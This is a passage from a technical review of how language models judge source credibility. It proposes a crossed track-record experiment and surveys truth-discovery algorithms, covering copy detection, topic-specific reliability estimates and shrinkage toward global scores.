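A single direction works for many outlets, and the ratings varied little across the six articles, which covered subjects from railways to public health. This is the best evidence so far that a model holds something like a global credibility score for news outlets. But the question was about each outlet as a whole, which encourages a global answer, and none of the eight outlets specializes in a topic. A model could still adjust for topic when it judges whether a particular claim is true.

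Liao and Cao had more success with prompting than Khan and colleagues. A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the outlet name's influence by 89%, possibly because their articles differed obviously in sourcing, which gave the model something else to judge by. Results from Song and colleagues fit this explanation. Telling agents that a shop's web address was unrelated to price had almost no effect, but adding the missing price to both products reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points in all five models tested.

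### Relevance or accuracy?

The New England Journal of Medicine result may not reflect topic-conditional trust, because a model could get it by matching a medical journal to a medical paper, without any information about how often the journal is wrong. The task was to choose a paper for a university seminar based on "relevance and scholarly value", and the two versions described the same research, so neither was more accurate.

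The 19% figure supports this reading. The journal was compared with 49 other venues, ten of which specialise in computer vision. If it had lost to those ten and beaten everyone else, it would have won 80% of its comparisons. It won only 19%, so it must also have lost to most of the venues in linguistics, physics and social science. It is hard to see why a leading medical journal would be less accurate about computer vision than most journals in those fields. But a vision paper looks out of place in a medical journal, and that could be enough to keep it off a reading list.

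Matching by relevance often works, because specialists usually know their own field best. It goes wrong when a specialist source is unreliable. A supplement shop may publish only health articles, and the Kalamazoo Beacon published only stories about one candidate, so both are highly relevant to the questions on which readers should trust them least.

Models can learn to associate a source with quality, at least for products. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three models to choose the better of two products. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good. When its name was on the better product in 20% of pairs, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. With an even split, they stayed close to 50%. Each shop had the same record throughout, so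 the experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn two different records for one shop.

### A crossed track-record test

An experiment could separate relevance from accuracy by giving a model two unfamiliar sources, each more accurate than the other on one of two topics. The model could first see 20 past statements from each source, ten on each topic, all marked right or wrong.

| Source | Right on topic 1 | Right on topic 2 | Right overall |
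|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| B | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 12 of 20 |

The model then gets new questions on which A and B disagree and exactly one is right. The main result is how often it sides with the source that has the better record on that topic. Both sources have a global score of 60%, so a model that uses only global scores has no reason to favour either and will average 50%. A model that uses the topic records should approach 100%. The model can't use relevance to choose between the sources, because both have published equally on both topics.

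If the past accuracy rates hold and the sources make their errors independently, A is right and B wrong on 63% of topic 1 questions (0.9 × 0.7), and B is right and A wrong on 3% (0.1 × 0.3). So A is right in about 95% of the conflicts on topic 1. The records are unlikely to be due to luck. A source that was 60% reliable on both topics would do at least this well on the first and this badly on the second about once in 400 tries.

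The test needs enough new questions to distinguish a model's score from chance. With 200 questions, a model that picks at random will score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. The two topics also need separate scores, because a model that always follows source A will get 100% on topic 1 and 0% on topic 2, which averages to 50%, the same as picking at random.

Several other things could produce a high or low score, and each needs a control.

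| Possible influence | Control |
|---|---|
| Order | Vary which source and topic come first, both in the records and in the new questions |
| Style | Put every statement in the same format, at the same length |
| Prior knowledge | Use fictional facts, and measure the model's choices without any track records first |
| Familiar names | Invent new source names for each trial, then swap the two names and keep the records in place |
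| Repetition | Show each source's answer once |
| Inability to use records at all | Add a version in which A is better on both topics |

The name swap is an established method. *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (Abolghasemi, 2026) swapped labels that marked documents as written by a human or by a language model. Three older models, including GPT-4, were more likely to cite documents with the human label, even when a language model had written them.

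Two further versions would make the test more informative. In the first, the source with the poor medical record has a name that sounds like a medical journal. A model that relies on the records will still score well above 50%, while one that relies on the names will score well below it. In the second, the new questions are on a third topic missing from both records. The records then favour neither source, so a model that strongly prefers one is generalising too far from that source's record.

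It would also help to have the model name the more reliable source for each topic as well as answer the questions. A model with a low score may recognise the better source and still not follow it, as in the SMeL Test.

### The nearest published tests

We know of no published test with exactly this design, though several include parts of it. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) describes a test of how much models trust a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending music. The tasks cover different subjects, but the models get no information about how well the expert or the algorithm performs. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that four models followed answers labelled as coming from human experts more than answers from other language models, even when the experts were wrong.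 This shows that the label affects which answers models follow, but these models also had no track record for the sources.

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) did provide track records. Its models saw how several other models had answered earlier questions (usually five), then used those models' answers to a new one. The strongest models identified the reliable source more than 85% of the time. To check whether a model was using the history, the researchers reversed the roles on the new question, so that the previously reliable source was wrong and the unreliable one right. A model that relies on history should then do much worse. Two small models, trained only to get the final answer right, mostly did about as well as before, so they had been judging the new answers on their merits. When the researchers made models write a profile of each source before seeing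 the new question, the reversal lowered accuracy much more, by over 40% for Gemini 3 Flash. But each source in these tests was reliable or unreliable in general, so a single reliability score per source was enough.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) contains the closest test. In one task, a partner works in two domains, X and Y, and its ability in one is independent of its ability in the other. The partner succeeds at a job in X, then succeeds or fails at a job in Y. The model must then either give the partner a final job in X or pay 3.5 for a guaranteed backup. The result in Y should not affect this decision, because giving the partner the job has an expected cost of 3.18 either way, which is less than the cost of the backup.

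After one success and one failure, a model that pooled the two domains would put the partner's chance of success at 60% or less. That raises the expected cost to at least 4.8, so the model would buy the backup instead. Chu and Huang's benchmark has five pairs of histories, including this one, in which the best choice stays the same. Five of the seven models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, chose correctly in all five pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.8 27B did so in four.

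These models can evidently track two domains separately when the instructions say that the domains are independent. In the crossed test, they would have to infer that independence from the records and then use it to settle a disagreement between two sources. The strongest current models could probably do this with a short, clearly labelled table. It would be harder if the records were scattered through a long conversation without topic labels.

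Even a perfect score would show only that a model can use records it has just read, not that it has learned from its training data that a real newspaper is more accurate on football than on medicine. To test whether it has learned this, researchers would have to measure the newspaper's accuracy on both subjects and then check whether the model's preferences match.

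## How can reliability be estimated without an answer key?

To find out how accurate a newspaper is on football, someone can check its old match reports against official results. Many subjects have no such answer key, or nobody has time to compile one. Truth discovery algorithms use conflicting statements alone to estimate both which statements are true and which sources are reliable. They start with a guess at either the true answers or the sources' reliabilities. They then alternate between scoring the sources against the current answers and using those scores in the odds formula to estimate the likely answers again.

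### The basic loop

Hwang and colleagues, whose system has a language model supply each source's answers, use one of the simplest versions. They adapted it from a 2014 method by Li and Yu for combining the labels of crowd workers. Every source starts with a weight of 1, and the algorithm repeats three steps until the weights stop changing:

1. For each question, choose the answer whose supporting sources have the largest total weight.
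2. For each source, calculate w, the share of its answers that match the chosen ones.
3. Give the source a new weight, *v = N × w − 1*, where N is the number of sources.

Suppose four websites state the season in which five festivals take place. Site B doesn't list the fifth.

| Festival | A | B | C | D | Chosen in round 1 | Chosen in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spring | spring | spring | summer | spring | spring |
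| 2 | summer | summer | winter | summer | summer | summer |
| 3 | autumn | autumn | spring | winter | autumn | autumn |
| 4 | winter | winter | summer | autumn | winter | winter |
| 5 | spring | – | autumn | autumn | autumn | spring |

In round 1 all weights are equal, so the most common answer is chosen for each festival. For festival 5 that is autumn, by two votes to one. A matches the chosen answers on four festivals out of five, B on four out of four, and C and D on two out of five each. The new weights are 4 × 0.8 − 1 = 2.2 for A, 3 for B, and 0.6 each for C and D.

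In round 2, spring has a weight of 2.2 for festival 5 and autumn has 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the algorithm switches to spring. The other four answers stay the same. A now matches all five answers, so its weight rises to 3, while C and D match only one and fall to −0.2. A site that named seasons at random would match about a quarter of the time and get a weight near zero, so votes from C and D count slightly against the answers they give. A third round changes nothing.

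The algorithm chose A's answer for the fifth festival because A and B had agreed on the other four. It didn't look up any of the festivals, so if A and B had both used the same outdated calendar, it could have rejected a correct majority answer.

### Agreement is not the same as accuracy

The loop measures a source's agreement with a weighted consensus, and that consensus can depend on very little evidence. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians. Two of the three say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, but in the survey's table truth discovery recovers the right answer, Hawaii.

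The basic loop needs some luck to reach the right answer. The sources name three different birthplaces for Mahatma Gandhi, so the first vote on his birthplace is a tie. If the algorithm picks the correct one, Porbandar, source 2 gets the highest weight and the loop settles on Hawaii as Obama's birthplace. If it picks Mumbai, source 3 gets the highest weight, and the loop ends up agreeing with source 3 on everything, including that Obama was born in Kenya and George Washington in Maryland. Both outcomes are stable, and nothing in the three sources' statements shows which is right.

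Agreement comes close to accuracy only under certain conditions. Li and colleagues note that many methods assume that sources make errors independently and that each source is equally likely to be right on every question. The second assumption is false for a source that is good on sport and poor on medicine. Sources must also be more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, show that with n equally likely false answers, this holds if the error rate is below n/(n + 1). When the answer is one of the four seasons, n is 3, so sources could be wrong almost 75% of the time and a large enough vote would still tend to pick the right one. Finally, sources must answer enough of the same questions.

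### Doctors, bookshops and the web

The idea is older than the web. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to combine patient histories that several doctors had taken, without knowing any patient's true answers. Their model gives each doctor a table of error rates instead of one reliability figure. For each true category, the table holds the probability that the doctor records each possible category. The model also estimates how common each category is. The loop is the same, except that it works with probabilities instead of firm choices:

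*the probability that the true category is k is proportional to how common k is × the product, over all doctors, of the probability that each would record what they did if the truth were k*

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through a case with three annotators and two categories. Two annotators choose category 1 and one chooses category 2, but the model gives category 1 a probability of only 11%, because the dissenter is more accurate and category 2 is four times as common. If the two categories were equally common, the probability would be 34%. The error tables also give no weight to the vote of a website that endorses every remedy.

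TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published in 2007, applied the loop to conflicting websites. It also counts similar answers as support for each other, so a site that gives a patient's height as 176 cm partly confirms one that gives 175 cm. TruthFinder treats an answer as true if at least one of the sites that give it is right. If three sites that are each 80% reliable agree, their answer therefore gets a probability of 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, even if ten equally reliable sites give a different one. Yin and colleagues recognised that this made the algorithm overconfident and added a dampening factor.

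*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) applied truth discovery to a large part of the web. The data were triples, simple facts such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), which 16 extraction programs had taken from web pages. Each source's vote has a weight of log(nA/(1 − A)), where A is the source's estimated reliability and n is again the number of possible false answers. This is the log-odds weight of the weighted majority vote except for the factor n, which makes a large difference. Suppose six pages are each 60% reliable, and four give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan. With one possible wrong answer, "American" gets a probability of 69%. With ten, it gets 99.5%, because independent sources would rarely choose the same wrong answer out of ten. When a false answer is popular, the same reasoning makes the algorithm far too confident.

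The main addition was a way to separate errors on the pages from the far more common errors made by the extraction programs. In one example, the programs extract "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times from eight pages, although four pages actually give USA, two give Kenya and two give no answer. The algorithm therefore estimates, in turn, whether each page really contains each fact, whether the fact is true, and how reliable each page and each program is. A page's score is the average probability that its facts are true, with less weight on facts that the page may not contain.

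The researchers used 2.8 billion triples to score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites, all with at least five triples that seemed correctly extracted. They checked 100 websites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Most of the other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, such as the language of each film on a site about Hindi films, and none failed because its facts were false. This suggests that high scores are usually deserved, though easy facts can inflate them. The check does not show how many reliable sites got low scores.

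The scores also had little to do with popularity. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's standing based on links. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

Knowledge-Based Trust worked best with a partial answer key. When the researchers set the starting reliabilities from Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of using a default of 80%, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.44 to 0.69. This is a standard measure of how well the algorithm ranked true facts above false ones. Freebase also supplied more than half of the labels for this test, so the gain may be smaller for facts it doesn't cover.

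### When most sources share an error

Suppose five sources answer yes/no questions independently and each is right 30% of the time. Their answers look exactly like those of five sources that are right 70% of the time on questions whose correct answers are reversed. No algorithm can distinguish the two cases using only the answers, so truth discovery has to assume that most sources are better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter note that the Dawid and Skene model fails in this way if too many annotators are adversarial.

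The assumption fails in practice too. Li and colleagues cite an information extraction task with 18 competing systems, in which 62% of the correct answers were each found by only one or two systems. Starting with equal weights would favour the majority there. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoVer* that false stories can spread faster than corrections on social media, which hurts any method that relies on how often a statement appears.

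The usual remedy is to check a few answers. If a source gets seven out of ten checked questions right, the odds are about 30 to 1 that it is right 70% of the time rather than 30%, assuming the two were equally likely beforehand. Li and colleagues report that even a small set of known answers can improve the results. The checked questions have to include some that the majority gets wrong, since questions that every source gets right reveal little about which sources to trust.

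### When sources copy each other

Copying is harder to deal with because it makes one source's errors look like a consensus. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs as a real case of a falsehood spreading across sources. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava use an example in which five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Source 1 is right about all of them, and sources 4 and 5 copy from source 3, though source 5 makes one mistake.

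| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
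| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gives the wrong employer for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy, and the basic loop then gives those wrong answers more weight. Sources 3 and 4 match the majority on all five researchers, so each gets a new weight of 4. Source 5 matches on four and gets 3, source 1 matches on two and gets 1, and source 2 matches on one and gets 0. The vote for DeWitt's wrong employer grows from 3–2 to 11–1. Source 1, the only fully accurate source, ends up with a quarter of the weight of the source that others copied. TruthFinder also accepts every claim from source 3.

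Dong and colleagues propose using shared mistakes to detect copying between sources. Two good sources will often agree because both are right, but they will rarely make the same mistake independently. Suppose that sources are wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible false answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its answers. Under their formula, each shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, each shared false answer by about 400, and each disagreement by 0.2.

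The algorithm then discounts the copies. If source 4 depends on source 3 with 99% probability, its vote counts for 1 − 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.21. Source 5 probably depends on both, so its vote counts for 0.21 × 0.21, or about 0.04. The three votes for Washington as Halevy's employer therefore total about 1.25.

At first the algorithm can't distinguish true answers from false ones, so it also assigns an 87% probability to copying between sources 1 and 2, which share three answers. This reduces their two votes for Google to a total of 1.3, just enough to win. Once the algorithm has accepted Google, it treats all the answers that sources 1 and 2 share as true. The probability of copying falls to 18%, and the total for Google rises to about 1.85.

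This corrects DeWitt and Halevy but not Carey, for whom BEA still has 1.25 votes against one each for UC Irvine and AT&T. When the researchers also weighted sources by estimated accuracy, the algorithm found Carey's employer in the fourth round. Its final accuracy estimates, with true values in parentheses, were 97% (100%) for source 1, 61% (60%) for source 2, 40% (40%) for sources 3 and 4, and 21% (20%) for source 5.

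They also tested the method on real listings from 877 online bookshops, using it to find each book's full author list. They checked 100 of the 1,263 books against the covers.

| Method | Books with the correct author list |
|---|---|
| Head count | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy only | 79% |
| Copy detection only | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with credit for similar author lists | 89% |
| TruthFinder | 83% |

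Forty-six of the bookshops had enough checked books to compare their estimated accuracy with their actual accuracy. On average, these shops were right 54% of the time. The best version of the algorithm estimated the average at 61%, and its estimate for a single shop was off by about 8 percentage points. TruthFinder without its similarity step estimated the average at 91%. A truth-discovery algorithm can therefore choose many of the right answers and still greatly overstate how reliable the sources are, which matters if a language model will use the scores.

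Copy detection works poorly when sources copy from a good source, because there are few shared mistakes to notice. The missed copying matters when the good source makes an error and all its copiers repeat it. Two sources can also share errors without copying, for example because they use the same extraction rules. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2014) extends the approach to such cases. Comparing every pair of sources also takes a lot of computation, and the Google researchers left copy detection out of Knowledge-Based Trust because nobody had made it work for billions of pages.

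### Coordinated falsehoods

Deceptive sources can avoid looking like copies. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava simulated 25 ordinary sources, only five of them independent, and added groups of falsifiers that all gave the same false answer to a chosen question. Even 1,000 falsifiers could not change a single answer when they copied everything from one another, but six could when they copied only half of their other answers and filled in the rest at random.

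Accurate falsifiers were even more effective. If their leader was right about everything else and the others copied 80% of its answers, four falsifiers could change one answer. Changing five answers took more than 700 falsifiers, because the shared false answers made the group detectable. The algorithm therefore resists a broad campaign by such a group fairly well but is poor at stopping a single well-prepared lie. A network of websites that published accurate local news and one shared falsehood just before an election would be very hard for it to detect.

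### When few questions overlap

A reliability estimate based on few answers is uncertain even with a perfect answer key. A source that gets four out of five questions right could plausibly have a true reliability between about 38% and 96%. With 80 right out of 100, the range is about 71% to 87%. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014) developed methods for calculating such ranges for crowd workers, which help distinguish bad workers from unlucky ones when deciding whom to drop.

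When sources rarely cover the same questions, the basic loop can also overrate them, because a source's own vote helps choose the answer the loop scores it against. A website that published only claims nobody else had made would always agree with itself and get a perfect score. A simple correction is to score each source only on questions that others also answer, and to leave out its own vote. But this leaves even fewer questions to score it on.

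Small samples are normal on the web. In Google's data, 74% of web addresses supplied fewer than five triples. The researchers combined such pages with others from the same site, which makes the estimates more stable but hides differences between the pages. Answer keys are often sparse too. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compares twelve truth-discovery methods and shows that testing them on a small set of known answers can bias the comparison.

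### Using language models to extract the statements

Most of these algorithms need a table of sources, questions and answers. To build one from news articles, a person or program must first extract the statements and work out which ones answer the same question. Correct answers can differ in their units or level of detail. One page may give the height of Everest as 29,029 feet and another as 8,848 metres, or one may say that Obama was born in Honolulu and another in Hawaii. Jarnac, Chabot and Couceiro (2024) observe in *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* that extracting facts, matching them and resolving conflicts each add errors.

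Language models can now do much of this work. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a Microsoft method that extracts a statement only when the model has high confidence in its reading of the text. This should keep the model's misreadings from counting against a source. It also means that a vaguely written source will be scored only on its clearest statements.

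Matching takes a lot of computation. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a method that compares every statement in a model's answer with every retrieved document, so 30 statements and 20 documents need 600 comparisons. Giving the model all the documents at once is faster but often less accurate, because models tend to merge or overlook contradictions in long texts. This is a serious fault for truth discovery, since contradictions are the main evidence about which sources are wrong.

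Zhang and colleagues also have a language model judge the evidence. The model decides whether each item supports or refutes a claim and rates the item from 0 to 1 on four qualities: how directly it addresses the claim, how well the details match, how trustworthy its source seems, and how much factual content it has. The program averages each item's four ratings, adds up the averages on each side and chooses the side with the larger total. The model can still reject a seemingly supported claim in a further check.

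They tested this on 33,686 disputed posts from X. They decided the correct verdicts using ratings by contributors to Community Notes, the platform's crowd-sourced fact-checking system. The method was right 86% of the time, but 81% of the posts were in the "refuted" category, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have done nearly as well. When both categories counted equally, the method's accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 50% for that program.

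This method keeps no record of how often a source has been right. The model judges each source's trustworthiness from whatever information comes with the item, so it may favor familiar names, as models do elsewhere. Truth discovery could supply that record, with the language model used only for extraction and matching. The separate error estimate for extractors in Knowledge-Based Trust would still be useful, because if one model misreads every source in the same way, the sources will appear to agree.

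## How can the estimate be made specific to a topic?

The loop in the previous section gives each source one weight and uses it for every question. The simplest way to make the weights specific to a topic is to sort the questions by topic and run the loop separately on each group. A newspaper then counts as two sources, one for football and one for medicine. The same approach works for other divisions, so a website could have one weight for people's birth dates and another for their occupations.

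The drawback is that each run has less data. *FaitCrowd* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2015) tested this approach on two datasets. In the first, 37,029 users of an Android app version of the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* gave 214,849 answers to 2,103 questions. In the second, 18 information extraction programs gave 2,538 answers to 328 questions about people and organisations. The researchers sorted the questions by wording, into 12 topics for the quiz and 8 for the extraction dataset, and ran existing truth-discovery methods on each topic separately. The table gives the error rates for some of these methods.

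| Method | Quiz, all together | Quiz, split by topic | Extraction, all together | Extraction, split by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head count | 9.8% | 10.1% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| TruthFinder | 18.2% | 20.5% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Weighting by accuracy | 9.1% | 10.7% | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| Dawid and Skene | 9.8% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| ZenCrowd, a simpler relative of Dawid and Skene | 9.0% | 9.9% | 15.6% | 12.8% |

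Splitting by topic made eight of nine methods worse on the quiz but helped four of eight on the extraction task, probably because the extraction task had more data per source. An average quiz user answered about six questions, or half a question per topic, while an average program answered 141, or about 18 per topic.

Many of the differences are too small to mean much. A head count uses no source scores, so splitting the data should not affect it. Its rise from 9.8% to 10.1% probably comes from ties being broken differently, and changes of a similar size in other rows could also be noise.

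### Learning topics, expertise and answers together

Ma and colleagues designed FaitCrowd to avoid splitting the data. It estimates the topics, each source's expertise on each topic and the right answers in a single model. Every question has one topic, and the probability that a source answers it correctly is:

*p = 1/(1 + exp(b − ρ × e))*

Here b is the difficulty of the question (zero for an average one), e is the source's expertise on the topic, and ρ is the fraction of all questions on the topic that the source seems to have answered correctly. The wrong answers share the remaining probability equally.

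Suppose a topic has 100 questions and two users both have an expertise of 45, the average the program assumes for the quiz. One has 10 correct answers, so ρ is 0.10 and p is 99% on an average question. The other has 2, so ρ is 0.02 and p is 71%. On a harder question with b = 2, p falls to 92% for the first user and 25% for the second, which is no better than guessing among four choices. Both users may have been right every time they answered, so the formula mixes reliability with coverage. This limits the influence of a user who got two lucky answers, but it also lets a prolific, moderately accurate source outweigh a specialist who rarely answers.

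The program starts with rough values and repeats three steps:

1. For each question, draw a topic and a right answer together. A combination is more likely if the topic is common, if the question's words fit it, and if sources with expertise on that topic gave that answer.
2. After each answer, adjust the source's expertise on the topic: *new e = e + 0.01 × [ρ × (c − p) − (e − μ)/σ²]*. Here c is 1 if the source's answer matches the one drawn in step 1 and 0 if it doesn't, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of expertise that the program assumes at the start.
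3. Adjust the difficulty of each question in a similar way, then recalculate ρ and the typical words of each topic.

In step 2, a correct answer raises expertise, especially if the program did not expect it. The last term pulls every estimate back towards μ, which prevents a few answers from producing an extreme value. (The paper prints the first term with the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since that would lower a source's expertise after a correct answer.)

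| Method | Wrong on quiz (of 2,103) | Wrong on extraction (of 328) |
|---|---|---|
| Head count | 206 | 37 |
| Best method with one score per source | 102 | 23 |
| FaitCrowd | 84 | 20 |
| FaitCrowd without question difficulty | 94 | 22 |
| FaitCrowd without difficulty or a filter for common words | 101 | 23 |

The gains were largest on hard questions. On the 44 hardest in the quiz, FaitCrowd made 5 errors, the best single-score method made 9 and a majority vote made 23. On one question, 25 users chose A, 12 chose B, 4 chose C and 7 chose D. Only FaitCrowd chose the right answer, D, because those seven users had more expertise on the topic.

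The last two rows of the table make the case for topic-level expertise look weaker. Without question difficulty and the filter for common words, FaitCrowd still had a separate expertise figure for every source and topic, but it did about as well as the best single-score method. The filter helps form sensible topics, so part of its contribution belongs to the topic approach, but question difficulty has nothing to do with topics. A version of FaitCrowd with only one topic would show how much the topics add, but the published results don't include one. The quiz results also use the values of μ and σ² that gave the highest accuracy on those same questions, which may slightly overstate FaitCrowd's accuracy.

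### Questions with several right answers

Some questions, such as who wrote a book, can have more than one right answer. A shop that lists only one of a book's two authors omits a correct answer but states nothing false. *Domain-Aware Multi-Truth Discovery from Conflicting Sources* (Lin and Chen, 2018) presents DART, an algorithm for such questions that allows a source's quality to vary by domain, such as history books or horror. *Enhancing domain-aware multi-truth data fusion using copy-based source authority and value similarity* (Azzalini, Piantella and colleagues, 2022) extends DART into an algorithm called STORM.

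STORM gives each source two scores in each domain. One is the average probability that the names it lists are right (r). The other is the average probability that names it omits, but other sources list, are wrong (w). The algorithm then updates the odds for each name:

*new odds = old odds × the product of r/(1 − r) over sources that list the name × the product of (1 − w)/w over sources that omit it*

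This is close to the odds formula for yes/no questions, except that STORM shrinks the effect of each factor by raising it to a power between 0 and 1. The power is larger for a source that covers more of the domain or that other sources often copy from within it. In an example from Azzalini and colleagues, two bookshops list Margaret Williams as an author of a book and a third omits her. The combined factor is 6.1, which raises the odds that she is an author from 9:1 to 55:1, or the probability from 90% to 98%.

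The next round starts from 98% and counts the same three shops again. Repeated rounds therefore push the figures towards 0 or 1. This does little harm when the algorithm only has to accept or reject a name, but it makes the figures too extreme to use as probabilities.

Azzalini and colleagues compared methods on author names for 58,093 books from 6,461 online shops, director names for 13,437 films from 15 websites, and flight arrival times from 38 websites. The domains were 18 book categories, 21 film genres and three airlines. They scored the methods by F1 on 872 books, 400 films and 7,778 flight records with known answers. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the right answers and adds few wrong ones.

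| Method | Separate scores by domain? | Books | Films | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | Yes | 0.874 | 0.856 | 0.795 |
| DART | Yes | 0.853 | 0.830 | 0.775 |
| SmartVote | No | 0.878 | 0.856 | 0.710 |
| LTM | No | 0.822 | 0.837 | 0.615 |
| PooledInvestment | No | 0.803 | 0.801 | 0.787 |
| Majority vote | No | 0.810 | 0.698 | 0.563 |

DART did worse than at least one method without domain scores on every dataset. On flights, that method had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers had tuned its cut-off for the best result. STORM did better than DART, but it also detects copying and merges different spellings of a name, so we can't tell how much the domain scores contributed to its lead. STORM was also statistically indistinguishable from SmartVote on books and films. Separate scores for each domain may help, but in these tests other design choices mattered at least as much.

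### Sending questions to the right workers

Crowdsourcing platforms can also use topic-level scores before anyone answers, to decide who gets which task. *DOCS* (Zheng, Li and Cheng, 2016) presents a system that identifies a task's domains using knowledge bases, which are large databases of facts. The system then uses those domains to assign tasks to workers and combine their answers. The paper gives the example of a basketball fan, who should be better at labelling a photo of the player Stephen Curry than one of the actor Leonardo DiCaprio.

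Choosing who answers can help more than reweighting the answers afterwards. If three independent workers are each right 60% of the time on a yes/no question, their majority is right 65% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. But a worker who gets only basketball questions never builds a record on anything else, so to discover other strengths, a system has to send each worker some questions outside their best domain.

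### The cost of a separate score for every topic

If someone checks statements against a reliable answer key, a standard formula gives the number they need:

*number of checks = 1.96² × p × (1 − p)/E²*

Here p is the source's true reliability, E is the acceptable error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Estimating a reliability of 0.80 to within 5 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 246 checks. Scoring 1,000 sources would take 246,000 checks, and scoring each of them separately on 50 topics would take about 12.3 million. At five minutes per check, that is about a million hours, or roughly 500 people working full time for a year.

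The real number would be smaller, because many sources publish nothing on most topics. The required precision also depends on the use. Accepting an error of up to 10 points would cut the total to about 3.1 million. Ranking two sources can take far fewer checks than measuring each precisely. If one source is right 90% of the time on medicine and another 60%, 20 checks of each will put them in the right order about 98% of the time. Twenty checks would be far too few to reliably rank sources that are right 82% and 78% of the time.

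### Combining a small record with the global score

A better option is to use the source's overall record as a starting point for each topic and let the topic record gradually replace it. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an estimate based on few observations towards a broader average. A simple version is:

*topic estimate = (m × g + number correct on the topic)/(m + number checked on the topic)*

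Here g is the global score and m is the number of observations the global score counts for. Suppose a source has a global score of 0.90, and 2 of its 5 checked medical statements are correct. With m = 20, the program adds 20 imaginary medical statements, 18 of them correct, to the 5 checked ones. The medical estimate is then (18 + 2)/25, or 0.80, instead of the raw 0.40.

| Correct medical statements | Raw score | Estimate with m = 20 |
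|---|---|---|
| 0 of 0 | None | 0.90 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 20 of 50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 200 of 500 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The estimate of 0.80 is still uncertain. Under the same assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the source's true medical reliability is between about 63% and 93%. If those assumptions were right, a record of 2 out of 5 or worse would occur only about 2% of the time, which is a good reason to check more of the source's medical statements.

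The result depends heavily on m, which should reflect how much reliability usually varies by topic. If v is the variance of sources' true topic reliabilities around their global scores, a suitable value is:

*m = g × (1 − g)/v − 1*

For a global score of 0.90, m = 20 is right if topic reliabilities typically differ from the global score by 6 or 7 points. If they typically differ by 15 points, m should be 3, and the same record of 2 out of 5 gives an estimate of 0.59 instead of 0.80. Choosing m well therefore requires good data on enough sources and topics to measure how large these differences usually are. A few hundred source and topic pairs with long records could provide that data, and the resulting m would improve the estimates for the thousands of pairs with short records.

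The estimate also depends on the average it moves towards. FaitCrowd pulls every source towards the same value on every topic. Using the source's own global score keeps more information, but it ignores that some topics are harder for everyone. Suppose sources are right 80% of the time overall but only 65% of the time on medicine. A source with a global score of 0.90 should then start lower on medicine, at 0.81 if its log-odds drop by as much as the average source's. If 2 of its 5 statements on medicine are correct, its estimate falls to 0.73.

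### When a global score predicts better

The choice between a global score and a raw topic score depends on two kinds of error. The global score is wrong by the gap between the source's overall reliability and its reliability on the topic, and more checks on other topics will not reduce it. The topic score does not have this error, but it is noisy when it is based on few checks.

If the true topic reliability is p, a raw score from n checks has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n. The squared error of a well-measured global score is just the gap squared. The two are equal when n is p(1 − p) divided by the gap squared. For a source that is right 80% of the time on the topic:

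| Gap between global and topic reliability | Checks needed before the raw topic score does better |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 64 |
| 10 points | 16 |
| 20 points | 4 |
| 30 points | 2 |

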